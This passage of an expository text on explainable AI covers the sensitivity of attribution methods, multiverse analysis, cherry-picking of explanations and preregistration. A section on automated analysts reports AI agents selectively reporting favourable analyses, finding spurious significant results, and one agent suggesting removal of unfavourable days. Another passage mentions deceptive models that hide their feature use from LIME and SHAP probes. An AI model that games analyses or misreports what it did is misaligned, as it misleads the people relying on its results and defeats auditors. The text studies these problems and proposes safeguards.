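| SmoothGrad | Noisy copies | 50, 100, 200, 500, 800 |
| Sliding patch | Width of the square, in pixels | 5, 17, 29, 41, 53 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Blur radius | 5, 10, 30 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | Search steps | 10, 150, 300, 450 |

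They also varied SmoothGrad's noise level, the random seed for LIME and Meaningful Perturbation, and LIME's number of samples and number of image regions.

Many heatmaps changed a lot, especially those made with the sliding patch. In one test, the image was a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a blank background. Patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels gave blank heatmaps because hiding so little of the ball hardly changed the output. When the ball was only 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch until it was larger than the ball. Patch width is a question-defining setting, and each heatmap correctly records how the output changes when a square of that size is hidden, although Bansal and colleagues call these results errors.

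The effect of a setting also depended on the model. A larger blur radius made Meaningful Perturbation's heatmaps noisier and sparser for ResNet, but smoother and more compact for the robust ResNet. The results of a sensitivity analysis on one model therefore don't reliably apply to another.

### Why averages hid the changes

Bansal and colleagues also scored each heatmap by how well it located the object and by deletion and insertion tests. These scores varied considerably for individual images, but the variation hardly showed in the dataset averages that researchers usually report.

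The reason is that gains on some images cancel losses on others. Suppose two images score 0.2 and 0.8 with one random seed, and 0.8 and 0.2 with the next. The average is 0.5 both times, although both explanations changed completely. If the changes are independent and have a standard deviation of $s$ per image, the average over $N$ images has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

With 1,735 images, this is about 42 times smaller than $s$.

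Averaging understates the effect of the seed in particular. Changing LIME's number of image regions produced 130.5 times as much variation in the average insertion score as changing its seed did. Part of that ratio probably comes from cancellation, because a new seed raises some scores and lowers others, while a new number of regions can shift most of them the same way. The cancellation doesn't help someone who receives a single explanation.

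Scores can exaggerate changes in explanations as well as hide them. Widening or narrowing the sliding patch by one pixel left the heatmaps almost identical, yet the localisation error for the two ordinary networks varied by about 10% of its mean. A sensitivity analysis should therefore compare the explanations themselves.

### Smoothing and two different models

Bansal and colleagues also found that smoothing can make two models' heatmaps look more alike. For one photograph, the plain gradients of ResNet and robust ResNet had a similarity of 0.52, where 1 means identical heatmaps. When they replaced ResNet's gradient with SmoothGrad, the similarity rose to 0.67 with 50 noisy copies and 0.74 with 800. Across all the photographs, smoothing increased the similarity by a factor of up to about 1.4. Guided backpropagation, another method of cleaning up gradients, raised the average similarity from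 0.239 to 0.377.

They warn that this could mislead users, since the two networks are quite different and classify 76% and 56% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. However, going from 50 to 800 copies only reduces SmoothGrad's random error, so the two networks' gradients may really be more alike when averaged over a neighbourhood than at a single point. Even so, someone who saw only the smoothed heatmaps could easily conclude that the networks make decisions in the same way. Comparisons of two models should include several noise levels, including zero.

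### Sweeps from 2026

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* rounds people's ages into 3, 5 or 10 bins, of either equal width or equal numbers of people, before a fixed model predicts their income. With three bins of equal width, every age below 41.3 becomes 29.2. The paper explains the predictions for 120 people under all six schemes. As a control, which SAM lacked, it compares each change in the age attribution with a noise floor, the change from rerunning the explainer on the exact ages with a new seed.

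SHAP's age attribution changed by more than the noise floor under all six binning schemes, with median changes between 2.4 and 59 times the floor. LIME's exceeded the floor under only two. The rankings hardly changed, and the median person kept the same top three features. The choice of bins usually wouldn't affect whether age was reported among the top three reasons, but it would often affect how much age was said to contribute.

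Rounding the ages changes the model's input, so part of the change in SHAP's attributions reflects that. The runs with exact and rounded ages shared their random draws, which cancels some of the noise, but the reruns used to set the noise floor had new draws. This makes the floor a strict test, so LIME's attributions could have really changed in the four schemes where they stayed below it.

Sweeps over baselines for Integrated Gradients mostly report average quality scores, which can stay steady even when individual heatmaps change, as SAM showed. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), standard Integrated Gradients was tested on 500 images and scored 0.156 with a baseline of zero, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. The paper's own variant stayed between 0.314 and 0.345. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients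 for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests twelve baselines and finds that their effects depend on the network.

Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, explained one input from each of four time-series datasets using ten different background sets, then compared the explanations directly. Kernel SHAP's attributions changed the most, while those from their own method, which scores groups of variables over stretches of time, changed much less. Four inputs are too few to show how often this happens, and some of the stability may come from the larger units, since a group's score can stay the same while the attributions within it shift.

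Applied researchers sometimes run a narrower check. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (He, Li and Gong, 2026) uses SHAP to study what makes slag-based concrete strong, and tests whether 200 background rows are enough for stable attributions. This suits a study that mainly interprets average importance over many mixtures. A lender explaining one refusal would need to check whether that applicant's attributions are stable.

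Some researchers choose a setting with a sweep, adjusting it step by step and looking for a region where the explanation stops changing. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) describes this approach in its catalogue of explanation metrics. Sweeping is a sensible way to choose the number of samples, but it can fail for kernel width, because LIME's explanations also stop changing once the kernel is very wide.

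### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Statistical analyses have a similar problem. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) cites a project in which independent analysts reanalysed 100 published social science findings using the original data. Only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original result.

Multiverse analysis, which Steegen and colleagues proposed in 2016, shows this variation. According to *IPMAN* (2026), the method originally repeated an analysis on every dataset that reasonable processing choices could produce. Researchers now vary the statistical model as well. One well-known multiverse concerns a claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people. It combines seven choices, such as which storms to exclude as outliers, into 1,728 analyses.

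A specification curve can display the results. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) describes it as an ordered curve of estimates, shown with the decisions behind each one. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), a grid under each curve marks the options each analysis used for the three choices that most often overturned the published result. If the marks for one option cluster at one end of the curve, that choice probably affects the estimates.

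Machine-learning researchers have borrowed these methods. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) proposes reporting results for all reasonable hyperparameter choices. *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse* (2022) applies the idea to optimisers, the programs that adjust a model's numbers during training. It finds that claims about which optimiser is better depend heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment.

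An explainer's settings can form a multiverse too. Suppose the lender must choose a comparison group and also decide whether to draw it from the past year or the past five years. Over five years, the average applicant had an income of 64 and savings of 15, and those just above the cutoff averaged 51 and 17. The result of interest is income's lead, meaning how many more points income cost the applicant than savings did. The four analyses, in order, make a small specification curve:

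| | Lowest | | | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income's lead | −15 | −3 | 14 | 20 |
| Comparison group | Near cutoff | Near cutoff | All applicants | All applicants |
| Period | Past year | Five years | Five years | Past year |

The lead is negative for both near-cutoff groups and positive for both groups of all applicants. The two periods are mixed along the curve. When the lender says which reason came first, it therefore has to specify whether it means near-cutoff applicants or all applicants, but the order would be the same for either period.

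### Finding the choice that matters

With seven choices and 1,728 results, the pattern is much harder to see. Analysts often fit a regression that predicts the result from the choices, and treat its coefficients as measures of importance. Rewolinski and colleagues found that such a regression fitted the hurricane multiverse poorly, with an adjusted R² of 0.49. Their alternative, DECIDE, uses the results directly:

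1. Find the analyses that are identical except for one choice.
2. Measure how much their results differ.
3. Summarise those differences over all combinations of the other choices.

The user picks the measure of difference and the summary. With the range and the mean, the total importance of choice $i$ is

$$\text{total}_i = \operatorname*{mean}_{b}\,\Bigl[\max_j r(j,b) - \min_j r(j,b)\Bigr]$$

where $r(j,b)$ is the result with option $j$ for that choice and options $b$ for all the others. Reversing the order of the operations gives the main effect, which is the part that remains after averaging over the other choices:

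$$\text{main}_i = \max_j\,\operatorname*{mean}_{b}\, r(j,b) - \min_j\,\operatorname*{mean}_{b}\, r(j,b)$$

In the loan example, changing the comparison group moves income's lead by 35 points with data from the past year and by 17 with data from five years, so the group's total importance is the average, 26. Changing the period moves the lead by 6 points for all applicants and by 12 for the near-cutoff group, for a total importance of 9. The group's main effect is also 26, but the period's is only 3, because using five years of data lowers the lead for one group and raises it for the other, and most of the effect cancels in the average.

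The same thing happens in the hurricane multiverse. Whether analysts took the logarithm of storm damage ranked third of the seven choices by total importance, at 1.035, but its main effect was only 0.001. These figures use variance instead of the range. A study that changes one setting at a time from the defaults, as SAM mostly did, can miss a choice that matters only in combination with others.

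Averages can also hide a rare but serious effect. Rewolinski and colleagues constructed a multiverse of 4,096 analyses in which one choice lowered a model's accuracy by 0.30 in only 32 analyses. That choice ranked last of twelve by average importance and first by the largest change it could cause. For a lender that wants to say "income was the main reason" without qualification, the largest change is the better measure, since a single defensible exception makes the statement false.

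### Who chooses the set

A sensitivity analysis still requires judgement, because someone has to choose which settings are defensible. If the lender added an applicant with no income and no savings as a baseline, neither sign would stay the same across all the settings. If it left out the near-cutoff group, income would rank first in every setting. Rewolinski and colleagues acknowledge that DECIDE has the same limitation, since leaving out a choice or an option changes the importance scores.

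*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) shows how much the set of analyses can affect the conclusion. It restricts three well-known multiverses to analyses that fit causal assumptions someone is prepared to defend. In one case, the result still looked fragile. In another, a notorious instability came from analyses that none of the stated assumptions supported. In the third, a result previously judged fragile now looked robust. A larger set isn't necessarily better. *IPMAN* mentions a political science multiverse with 3.6 billion specifications, far too many for anyone to examine individually.

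A list of settings with reasons gives critics something definite to dispute. They can challenge a reason, or name a missing setting and show that it changes the result. A statement about every run is also harder to manipulate than an average, such as the averaged ranks used to compare explainers under many test settings. Adding ten near-copies of one baseline would shift an average, but it couldn't change whether "income lowered the score in every run" is true. This protection is weaker for a refused applicant, who usually can't run the lender's model.

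### Agreement from a shared flaw

Every run may share the same fault. If they all use marginal filling, they all rely on the model's outputs for impossible cases. The deceptive models in Rawal and colleagues' tests are an extreme example, because they use a harmless feature whenever LIME or SHAP feeds them artificial inputs. A user who tried many kernel widths and background datasets on such a model would probably see the harmless feature ranked first each time.

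Agreement across runs therefore shows only that a finding doesn't depend on the settings the user varied. If the user suspects a setting that all the runs share, they can vary that too, for example by adding runs with conditional filling. They can also check some findings without an explainer. If every run indicates that a low income hurt the applicant, the lender can raise the income, leave the savings unchanged and see whether the score goes up.

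### Disagreement that is not error

Changing the baseline changes the question, so the spread between the results isn't a margin of error. Averaging the two original loan explanations gives the halfway row of the sweep. That row ranks income first, but it compares the applicant with someone the applicant never asked about.

*FRInGe* (2026) describes several methods that average Integrated Gradients over many baselines. Averaging is suitable when the baselines are drawn from a single comparison group, but not when they come from different groups.

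*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) draws a similar distinction for a different kind of explanation, automatic descriptions of what components inside a language model respond to. It studies scores for how well these descriptions fit. On several measures, the ten or twenty best-scoring components in one random draw of text overlapped with those in another about as much as expected by chance, so the differences between draws were noise. The best components also differed between sources of text, but the paper suggests these differences may be genuine.

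When the differences are genuine, the user should report each result with the question it answers. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage because it makes that question clear. The lender also makes the question clear when it states in its letter whom it compared the applicant with.

Separate results become unwieldy when there are dozens of settings and features. A user can then keep the part of the ranking that never changes, by placing one feature above another only if every run does. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) mentions these consensus partial orders as a proposal for combining attributions from different models. Suppose three runs rank four features like this:

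| Run | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Income | Savings | Debt | Age of account |
| B | Savings | Income | Debt | Age of account |
| C | Income | Savings | Age of account | Debt |

Income and savings both rank above debt and age of account in every run, but the order within each pair varies. The lender can name income and savings as the two main reasons, as long as it doesn't say which ranked first.

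## Picking the settings that give a favourable explanation

Explanation shopping means running an explainer with several settings and reporting the explanation its user prefers, without disclosing the others. For example, a lender could run SHAP with several defensible baselines and send the applicant only the explanation it likes best. It could instead report only what all the runs agree on.

For the refused applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 10, income ranked first in the comparison with the average applicant, and savings ranked first in the comparison with people just above the cutoff. Suppose the lender, which critics have accused of turning away low earners, runs both comparisons, sends a letter that puts savings first, and doesn't mention the other run. Even if every number in the letter is correct, it misleads the applicant, who will assume that the lender would have used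 the same comparison whatever the result.

### What counts as shopping

Trying many settings is acceptable in itself, and a sensitivity analysis requires it. It becomes a problem when the user chooses a setting because of the explanation it produces and doesn't report the others.

Debugging also involves throwing explanations away. A developer who reruns Integrated Gradients with more steps because the attributions don't sum to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline is correcting a fault they could have spotted without knowing which feature ranked highest. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction at Meta, where an AI agent helps staff analyse product experiments. Debugging "may look anywhere", but the decision to launch a product should rest on measures, success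 criteria and a duration that staff fixed before the experiment began.

Choosing a baseline to suit a stated purpose isn't shopping for a favourable explanation, even if the lender likes the result. Suppose an applicant asks why they narrowly missed out, and the lender compares them with applicants near the cutoff. A fair test is whether the lender would have kept that comparison group if the explanation had ranked income first. Some purposes make this hard to judge. *Explanation Hacking* (2024) argues that explanations meant to tell people what to change can lead to a problematic kind of hacking, and that explanations should aim at understanding instead. For example, a lender that says it only wants to give useful advice can use that purpose to justify leaving out any feature the applicant can't change, even if that feature counted most.

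People can also select explanations without meaning to, and the reader ends up with the same explanation as if they had done it deliberately. An analyst gets a puzzling explanation, suspects a mistake, tries another baseline and stops when the result makes sense. If the first explanation had seemed plausible, they would probably have accepted it without checking. Over many cases, this habit favours what the analyst already believed, and it is least reliable when the model relies on something nobody expected.

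### How quickly a search pays off

Suppose income is among the top three features under 90% of settings, and the lender would rather not mention it. If the lender tries $n$ settings and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of them leaves income out is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

For 20 tries, this is 0.88. Seven are enough for a better than even chance.

| Share of settings with the feature in the top three | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
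| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 90% | 41% | 88% | over 99% |
| 60% | 92% | over 99% | over 99% |

Runs with different random seeds are close to independent, because each seed makes the program draw a fresh sample. Savings was among the top three features in three of the five SHAP runs for Alice, the borrower in Hwang and colleagues' example. If that share held in the long run, a lender that wanted to keep savings out of the top three would need two and a half runs on average. Drawing more samples in each run makes it much harder to get a favourable explanation by changing the seed.

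Tries that vary other settings are far from independent, because every run explains the same model and input, and a kernel width of 0.76 gives almost the same result as 0.75. If 20 tries are effectively four groups of five near-copies, the chance of losing a 90% feature at least once falls from 88% to 34%. If all 20 are near-copies, it falls to about 10%.

But a lender who knows that the choice of comparison group decides whether income or savings comes first needs only one extra run, not a random search. The figure of 0.88 therefore illustrates how fast a random search can succeed, and a real search could do better or worse. Switching the comparison group doesn't always change which feature comes first. For the applicant who earns 20, income came first with both groups.

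### A definition of cherry-picking

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, studied this problem for a different kind of explanation, the counterfactual, which describes what would have to change for the decision to go the other way. There are usually many counterfactuals to choose from. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) reports more than 100 for each person in the German credit data.

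In Hinns and colleagues' opening example, a lender tells a refused woman that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender had said it prefers explanations that change fewer features, so it should have reported the single change of gender. It broke its own rule in order to hide the model's use of gender.

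The formal definition starts from a set of models $F$ and a set of explanation methods $\mathcal{A}$, in which each random seed counts as a separate method. The candidates for applicant $x$ are all the explanations these can produce:

$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \{A_f(x) : f \in F,\; A \in \mathcal{A}\}$$

A utility function $u(x, e)$ scores each candidate $e$, and a fixed rule breaks ties, so the candidates have a strict order. An explanation is cherry-picked if it doesn't come first:

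$$\text{rank}_x(e) > 1$$

Motive plays no part in this definition, so a provider that reports the second-best candidate because of a bug has cherry-picked too. The definition also assumes that the provider chose sound models, methods and utility without regard to the explanations they would give. A second example shows how much depends on that assumption. The applicant is a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job, and any of these five changes would get her the loan:

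| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| B | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 |
| C | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| D | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 |
| E | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 |

If the rule is to change as few features as possible, A comes first. A lender that reports C instead, to keep gender out of the letter, is cherry-picking. It can then claim that its rule was to pick the nearest candidate with each feature scaled to run from 0 to 1, which puts C first. Hinns and colleagues call it omittance when a provider leaves out the rule it really used and discloses a reasonable one that it found after seeing the candidates.

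C is nearest by a small margin, which depends on how income is scaled. The distances above scale income over the €10,000 range that the candidates happen to cover. Over a range of €50,000, with the other features scaled as before, A would be nearer, at 1.002 against 1.020 for C. A lender that didn't like the result of one distance measure could try another.

### What an auditor can detect

An outside auditor knows only what the provider discloses. Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

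- With full procedural access, the auditor has the stated models, methods and utility, together with the code and the random seeds.
- With partial access, something is missing, such as a seed or the model itself.
- With explanation-only access, the auditor has nothing but the explanations.

The full-access experiment used Adult, a census dataset often used to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals, ran with ten seeds, giving ten candidate counterfactuals per person. The provider secretly avoided explanations that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status.

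An audit of ten people was enough to catch this provider when it claimed to report the nearest candidate, because some of the reported explanations were not the nearest. Auditing the same ten people turned up no problems when the provider claimed to report the candidate with the fewest changes. Candidates often tie on the number of changes, so the provider could often avoid the sensitive features without adding changes. Among the first 100 people, eight had an explanation worse than the best available.

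The paper concludes that detection is extremely limited in practice, but this result is more encouraging. If 8% of cases expose the provider, a random sample of ten will miss all of them 43% of the time, while a sample of 50 will do so less than 2% of the time. A larger audit also makes omission harder, since the rule that the provider discloses afterwards has to fit every case. However, even a perfect match shows only that the stated procedure could have produced the explanations. The provider may have run other procedures without disclosing them.

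Partial access is much worse for the auditor. DiCE's random mode replaces one feature with a value from another person's record, then tries two features, then three, and returns the first change that reverses the decision. The result depends heavily on the seed. Hinns and colleagues ran it with 50 model seeds and 50 counterfactual seeds, with and without a ban on changing sensitive features, and averaged the number of changed features over 500 people in each run. In 25 of the 100 pairs of runs with matching seeds, the run with the ban changed fewer features on average. An auditor who expected cherry-picked explanations to change more features would have cleared the provider in those cases. The ban can lower the average because it sometimes prevents a crude search from making useless changes.

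Average scores are a weak test for this kind of selection. The auditor could instead count how often sex appears in the 500 explanations. A count of zero would be suspicious if ordinary runs usually mention it at least once. The provider could reply that advice should leave out things people can't change, so the auditor could detect the ban from the count but not tell whether the provider had an honest reason for it.

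Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable with explanation-only access if nothing restricts the models, the methods or the utility. Every possible explanation could then come from some pair of model and method, so all of them are candidates, and no finite procedure can rule out a better one.

This assumption goes far beyond ordinary secrecy, because an auditor who has never seen a bank's model still knows a good deal about what it could be. If everything is admissible, every explanation except one also counts as cherry-picked, so the definition barely distinguishes between explanations. Hinns and colleagues acknowledge that computers store numbers with finite precision, which usually makes the set of candidates finite, though enormous. An auditor can show that a provider cherry-picked by finding one better candidate, but may have to check every candidate to show that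 it didn't.

Partial knowledge of the model can help expose a false account. Suppose a lender claims to use a linear model, but its explanations imply that earning more than €50,000 gets women approved and men refused. No linear model behaves like that, so something in the lender's account is false.

### Does this apply to attributions?

Hinns and colleagues didn't test attributions, so whether they can be manipulated in the same way is a matter of argument. Undisclosed runs are as much a problem for SHAP as for DiCE. An auditor who repeats a SHAP run with the disclosed settings and gets the same attributions still doesn't know what else the lender tried. Omittance works too, with the purpose of the explanation taking the place of the utility. The lender that put savings first can write that it compares refused applicants with people who narrowly passed. The commentary on Regulation B accepts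 that comparison, and nobody could tell from the letter that the lender chose it after seeing both results.

The definition is harder to apply to attributions than to counterfactuals. Counterfactuals can be roughly ranked, since a small change is generally better than a large one, and anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model on the changed input. But nothing ranks the attribution "income −30, savings −10" above "income −5, savings −20". The definition therefore works only if the lender has named a rule for choosing its settings. A quality score could be that rule, but a lender can manipulate the score's settings too.

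*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* concludes that when the provider and recipient of an explanation have opposed interests, the provider can pick whichever plausible explanation suits it. If the settings define the question an explanation answers, a single explanation picked this way may contain no error for an auditor to find.

An auditor can detect this more easily in two situations. If the lender picked a random seed that happened to give a favourable order, an auditor with access to the model can run SHAP with many more samples and see that the order doesn't hold. If the lender picks a baseline separately for each letter, it leaves a pattern in which some applicants are compared with the average and others with the near-cutoff group for no stated reason. A lender that uses one baseline for everyone may still have chosen it for a favourable explanation,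 but it then has to accept whatever that baseline gives for thousands of other applicants.

### X-hacking: choosing the model instead

An analyst can also keep the explainer's settings fixed and search through models of similar accuracy until one gives the desired explanation. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) call this X-hacking in their paper of the same name. Such models are easy to find with AutoML software, which automatically builds and compares many models.

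They started from a random forest with default settings on each of 23 datasets. They then looked for a model at least as accurate in which the forest's most important feature, measured by mean absolute SHAP value, was no longer in the top three. Their simplest approach was to run ordinary AutoML software for an hour per dataset and look through the results. On about a third of the datasets, they found no model that was more accurate and met the goal, while on a similar share almost every more accurate model met it.

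They then built a program that searched for high accuracy and a low SHAP value at the same time. It found a suitable model within an hour on 15 of the 23 datasets, taking under six minutes on 14 of those and 55 minutes on the other, German credit. In a 12-hour test, they tried to reduce the importance of the top four features from each dataset, 92 in total. For most features, the directed search was about three times as fast as a random one. For 20 of the 92, neither search found a defensible model.

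Redundancy between features explains much of the difference. If income and savings carry much of the same information, one accurate model can rely mainly on income and another mainly on savings. In simulations, Sharma and colleagues could reverse the direction of a feature's SHAP values without losing accuracy when other features carried the same information, but not when that feature was the only source.

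The standard for a defensible model was low, since a random forest with default settings is often easy to beat. SHAP also used only 50 background rows, so random error may account for some of the changes in rank. Neither point undermines the main finding that requiring accuracy alone still leaves many explanations to choose from. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone has picked a favourable explanation this way in practice.

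X-hacking differs from searching for favourable explainer settings because each model's explanation may be accurate for that model. It is mainly a threat when someone uses a model to draw conclusions about the world, such as whether a drug causes harm, or when a lender has yet to decide which model to use. After refusing a loan, the lender must explain the model that made the decision, so it can choose only the explainer's settings. Sharma and colleagues also mention an earlier attack in which a deliberately chosen background dataset can mislead an audit based on SHAP.

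### Cheap automated analysts

Searching through an explainer's settings has never taken much work. At ten seconds per SHAP explanation, roughly the speed in one of Hwang and colleagues' experiments, trying 243 combinations takes about 40 minutes. Deciding which settings to try and finding a respectable reason for each is harder. AI agents can now do both for statistical analyses, which raise much the same problem.

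Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had AI agents test one hypothesis on each of three datasets. The hypotheses concerned skin colour and red cards in football, AI assistance and programming speed, and television news and political views. The study fixed the quantity to estimate, but the agents chose how to clean the data and which statistical model to fit. The study used four language models from 2025 and five sets of instructions, which ranged from being sceptical of the hypothesis to maximising the evidence for it without mentioning this in the report. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs.

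The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programming between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking instructions. The auditor rejected more than half of the runs with confirmation-seeking instructions and just over a fifth of the others. These rejections narrowed the gap but did not close it. The auditor could see every step the agents took, but someone who receives an explanation usually sees only the result.

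Merely telling the agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible had a modest effect. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found a stronger effect from beliefs alone. Agents told to favour or oppose immigration reached different conclusions about its effect on support for the welfare state, and the gap was 72% as large as the one between human researchers with those views. Each agent tried different analyses, fitting 100 models in all, and then tended to report one that suited its assigned belief. Having that many models to choose from may have let beliefs influence the result more. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Across four such questions, an AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the reported analyses, and most human reviewers found none in 78% of a smaller sample.

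The evidence is mixed. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), telling two coding agents to look for results that fit the hypothesis barely changed their estimates, but it reversed one agent's overall verdict.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. An analysis fixed in advance would give a statistically significant result 5% of the time. The agents reported one 54% to 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. By the same arithmetic as before, someone would reach 54% by running 15 independent tests and reporting the best, and 88% by running about 41.

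Daley and colleagues saw this happen at Meta. Some staff asked the agent whether any seven-day period gave a significant result, and in a number of sessions the agent itself suggested removing unfavourable days. Analysts' time used to limit such searches, but an extra comparison now takes seconds.

None of these studies involved explainers, but an agent that chooses a baseline has the same kind of freedom. If a user asks for "a clear explanation the customer will accept", the agent might produce a dozen, pick a favourable one, and give a sensible reason for it without mentioning the rest. The user would then pass it on without knowing how it was chosen.

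Agents can also make selection easier to catch. Miao and colleagues point out that software can log every analysis an agent tries, which human researchers rarely do. The log is of little use to an applicant if the lender keeps it, but Gunsilius and colleagues have a test that doesn't need a log. They reset the agent, rerun it on random parts of the data, and check whether it picks the same analysis more often when the result looks favourable than it does overall. In one application, GPT-6-Luna picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, even though it had explicitly tried to restrain its own search. An auditor could adapt the test to explainers by giving the lender's agent many applicants and checking whether it keeps a baseline more often when the explanation suits the lender. The auditor would need access to the same agent the lender used, with the same instructions.

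## Fixing and disclosing settings in advance

A lender that commits to a baseline before an application arrives can't have based that choice on the applicant's explanation. Researchers in medicine and psychology make this kind of commitment through preregistration. Before collecting data, they file their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses with a registry that records the date. Readers can then compare the plan with the published study. ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry launched in 2000, holds more than half a million entries, as Vaccaro (2026) notes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*.

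For an explainer, the record would fix every setting before anyone sees an explanation of the cases it covers. It would also fix how the user turns the attributions into a statement, because a lender with fixed attributions could still choose whether to report three reasons or four.

### A sample record

The record below is for a lender whose model uses twelve features and has a pass mark of 80.

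| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Filed | 4 January 2027, with an outside auditor |
| Covers | Every refusal by credit model 3.2 of an application received from 1 February 2027 |
| Question | Why did this applicant score lower than people who narrowly passed? |
| Explainer and version | Kernel SHAP, library version 0.47, feature selection off |
| Output explained | The score, in points |
| Baseline | Everyone who applied in 2026 and scored from 80 to 90, with marginal filling |
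| Sample rule | All 4,096 combinations; five runs with 200 random background rows each. If the fourth and fifth reasons are within two standard errors of each other, five new runs with 1,000 rows each |
| Kernel width | None, because SHAP has no width |
| Seed policy | The application number followed by the digits 1 to 5 |
| Reported summary | The four most negative attributions, averaged over the five runs, in order, with the comparison group named. Any remaining tie for fourth place adds a fifth reason |
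| Permitted deviations | Repairs to faults that staff can detect without seeing the ranking, such as a crashed run. The lender keeps both results |
| Earlier runs | Both this baseline and the average applicant, on 300 refusals from 2025. The leading reason differed in 90 |
| Later check | Every quarter, 200 random refusals rerun against the average applicant. The lender publishes how often the leading reason changes |

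The baseline entry is a rule for finding the rows, so staff have no choice to make when a case comes up. The seed policy also leaves them no choice, and it gives each applicant a different set of background rows so that one unlucky sample can't distort every letter. A record for LIME would need a kernel width and a reason for it, such as the size of change that applicants can realistically make.

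### One-off studies and deployed systems

A researcher who explains a model once, for a paper, could file a record like this with a registry such as OSF or AsPredicted, which can keep it private until the paper is ready. In this case, the time stamp is weak evidence that the settings were fixed in advance, because the model and the inputs usually exist already and the researcher could run the explainer, look at the results and then register. A colleague could prevent this by holding back the inputs until the researcher has filed the record.

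A lender is better placed to fix settings in advance because new applications keep arriving, and nobody can run an explainer on them before they arrive. But it needs a standing procedure that covers thousands of letters and still works when the model changes. When the lender retrains the model or updates the SHAP library, it should file a new, dated version of the record that gives the reason for the change and applies only to later applications.

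Programmers already use version control, which keeps every past version of a file. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) suggest storing registration forms in the project's code repository as a simple time stamp. But the owner of a repository can rewrite its history, so a lender should also give a copy to someone outside the company.

The lender also needs a log of every run, with the applicant, the version of the record, the seed, the result and whether the lender sent it. The explainer's software should write the log automatically, since someone who discards an unwelcome explanation is unlikely to log it. Under the sample record, 10,000 refusals should produce 50,000 runs, plus those that the sample rule and the quarterly check require, and an auditor can ask about any others. The log can't capture runs on a copy of the model kept on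 another computer.

### Evidence from neighbouring fields

Hofman and colleagues proposed preregistration for predictive models because modellers also have many choices that affect how good their results look. In an earlier study of how widely social media posts spread, a model that predicted whether a post would get at least ten re-posts was close to 100% accurate. When predicting the number of re-posts, the model explained only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both tasks could publish only the first result.

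Their template has two forms. The modeller completes the first before training, stating the research question, the outcome to predict, the features, the data and the measure of success. The modeller completes the second after training but before the final test, recording the finished model, any changes to the original plan, and whether they have already seen the test data.

The researchers tried the forms with six PhD students in individual 90-minute sessions. The students had to predict depression among US teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome measures and 24 possible predictors. Several needed reminders to commit to specific choices. One had registered a plan to fill in missing answers with the mean, later decided that the most common answer would be better, but kept to the mean because of the plan. Five of the six saw benefits in the procedure. But when asked what they would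 do about a disappointing test result, three described steps that would reuse the test data, which the procedure is supposed to prevent.

Hofman and colleagues believe that several students might have produced biased results without the forms. The study had no comparison group, so it can't confirm this. It shows that people can use the forms in a short session, and that some will misunderstand their purpose.

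The two-form design suits explainers. A lender could fix the question-defining settings on the first form, before running the explainer, because the reason for choosing a baseline comes from the applicant's question. It could then run the explainer on past applicants to find out how many samples are needed, and fix the error-controlling settings on the second form. Hofman and colleagues gave their students practice data with the outcomes shuffled, so the students could study each variable without seeing which ones predicted depression. The lender could similarly hide the feature names while it tests sample sizes.

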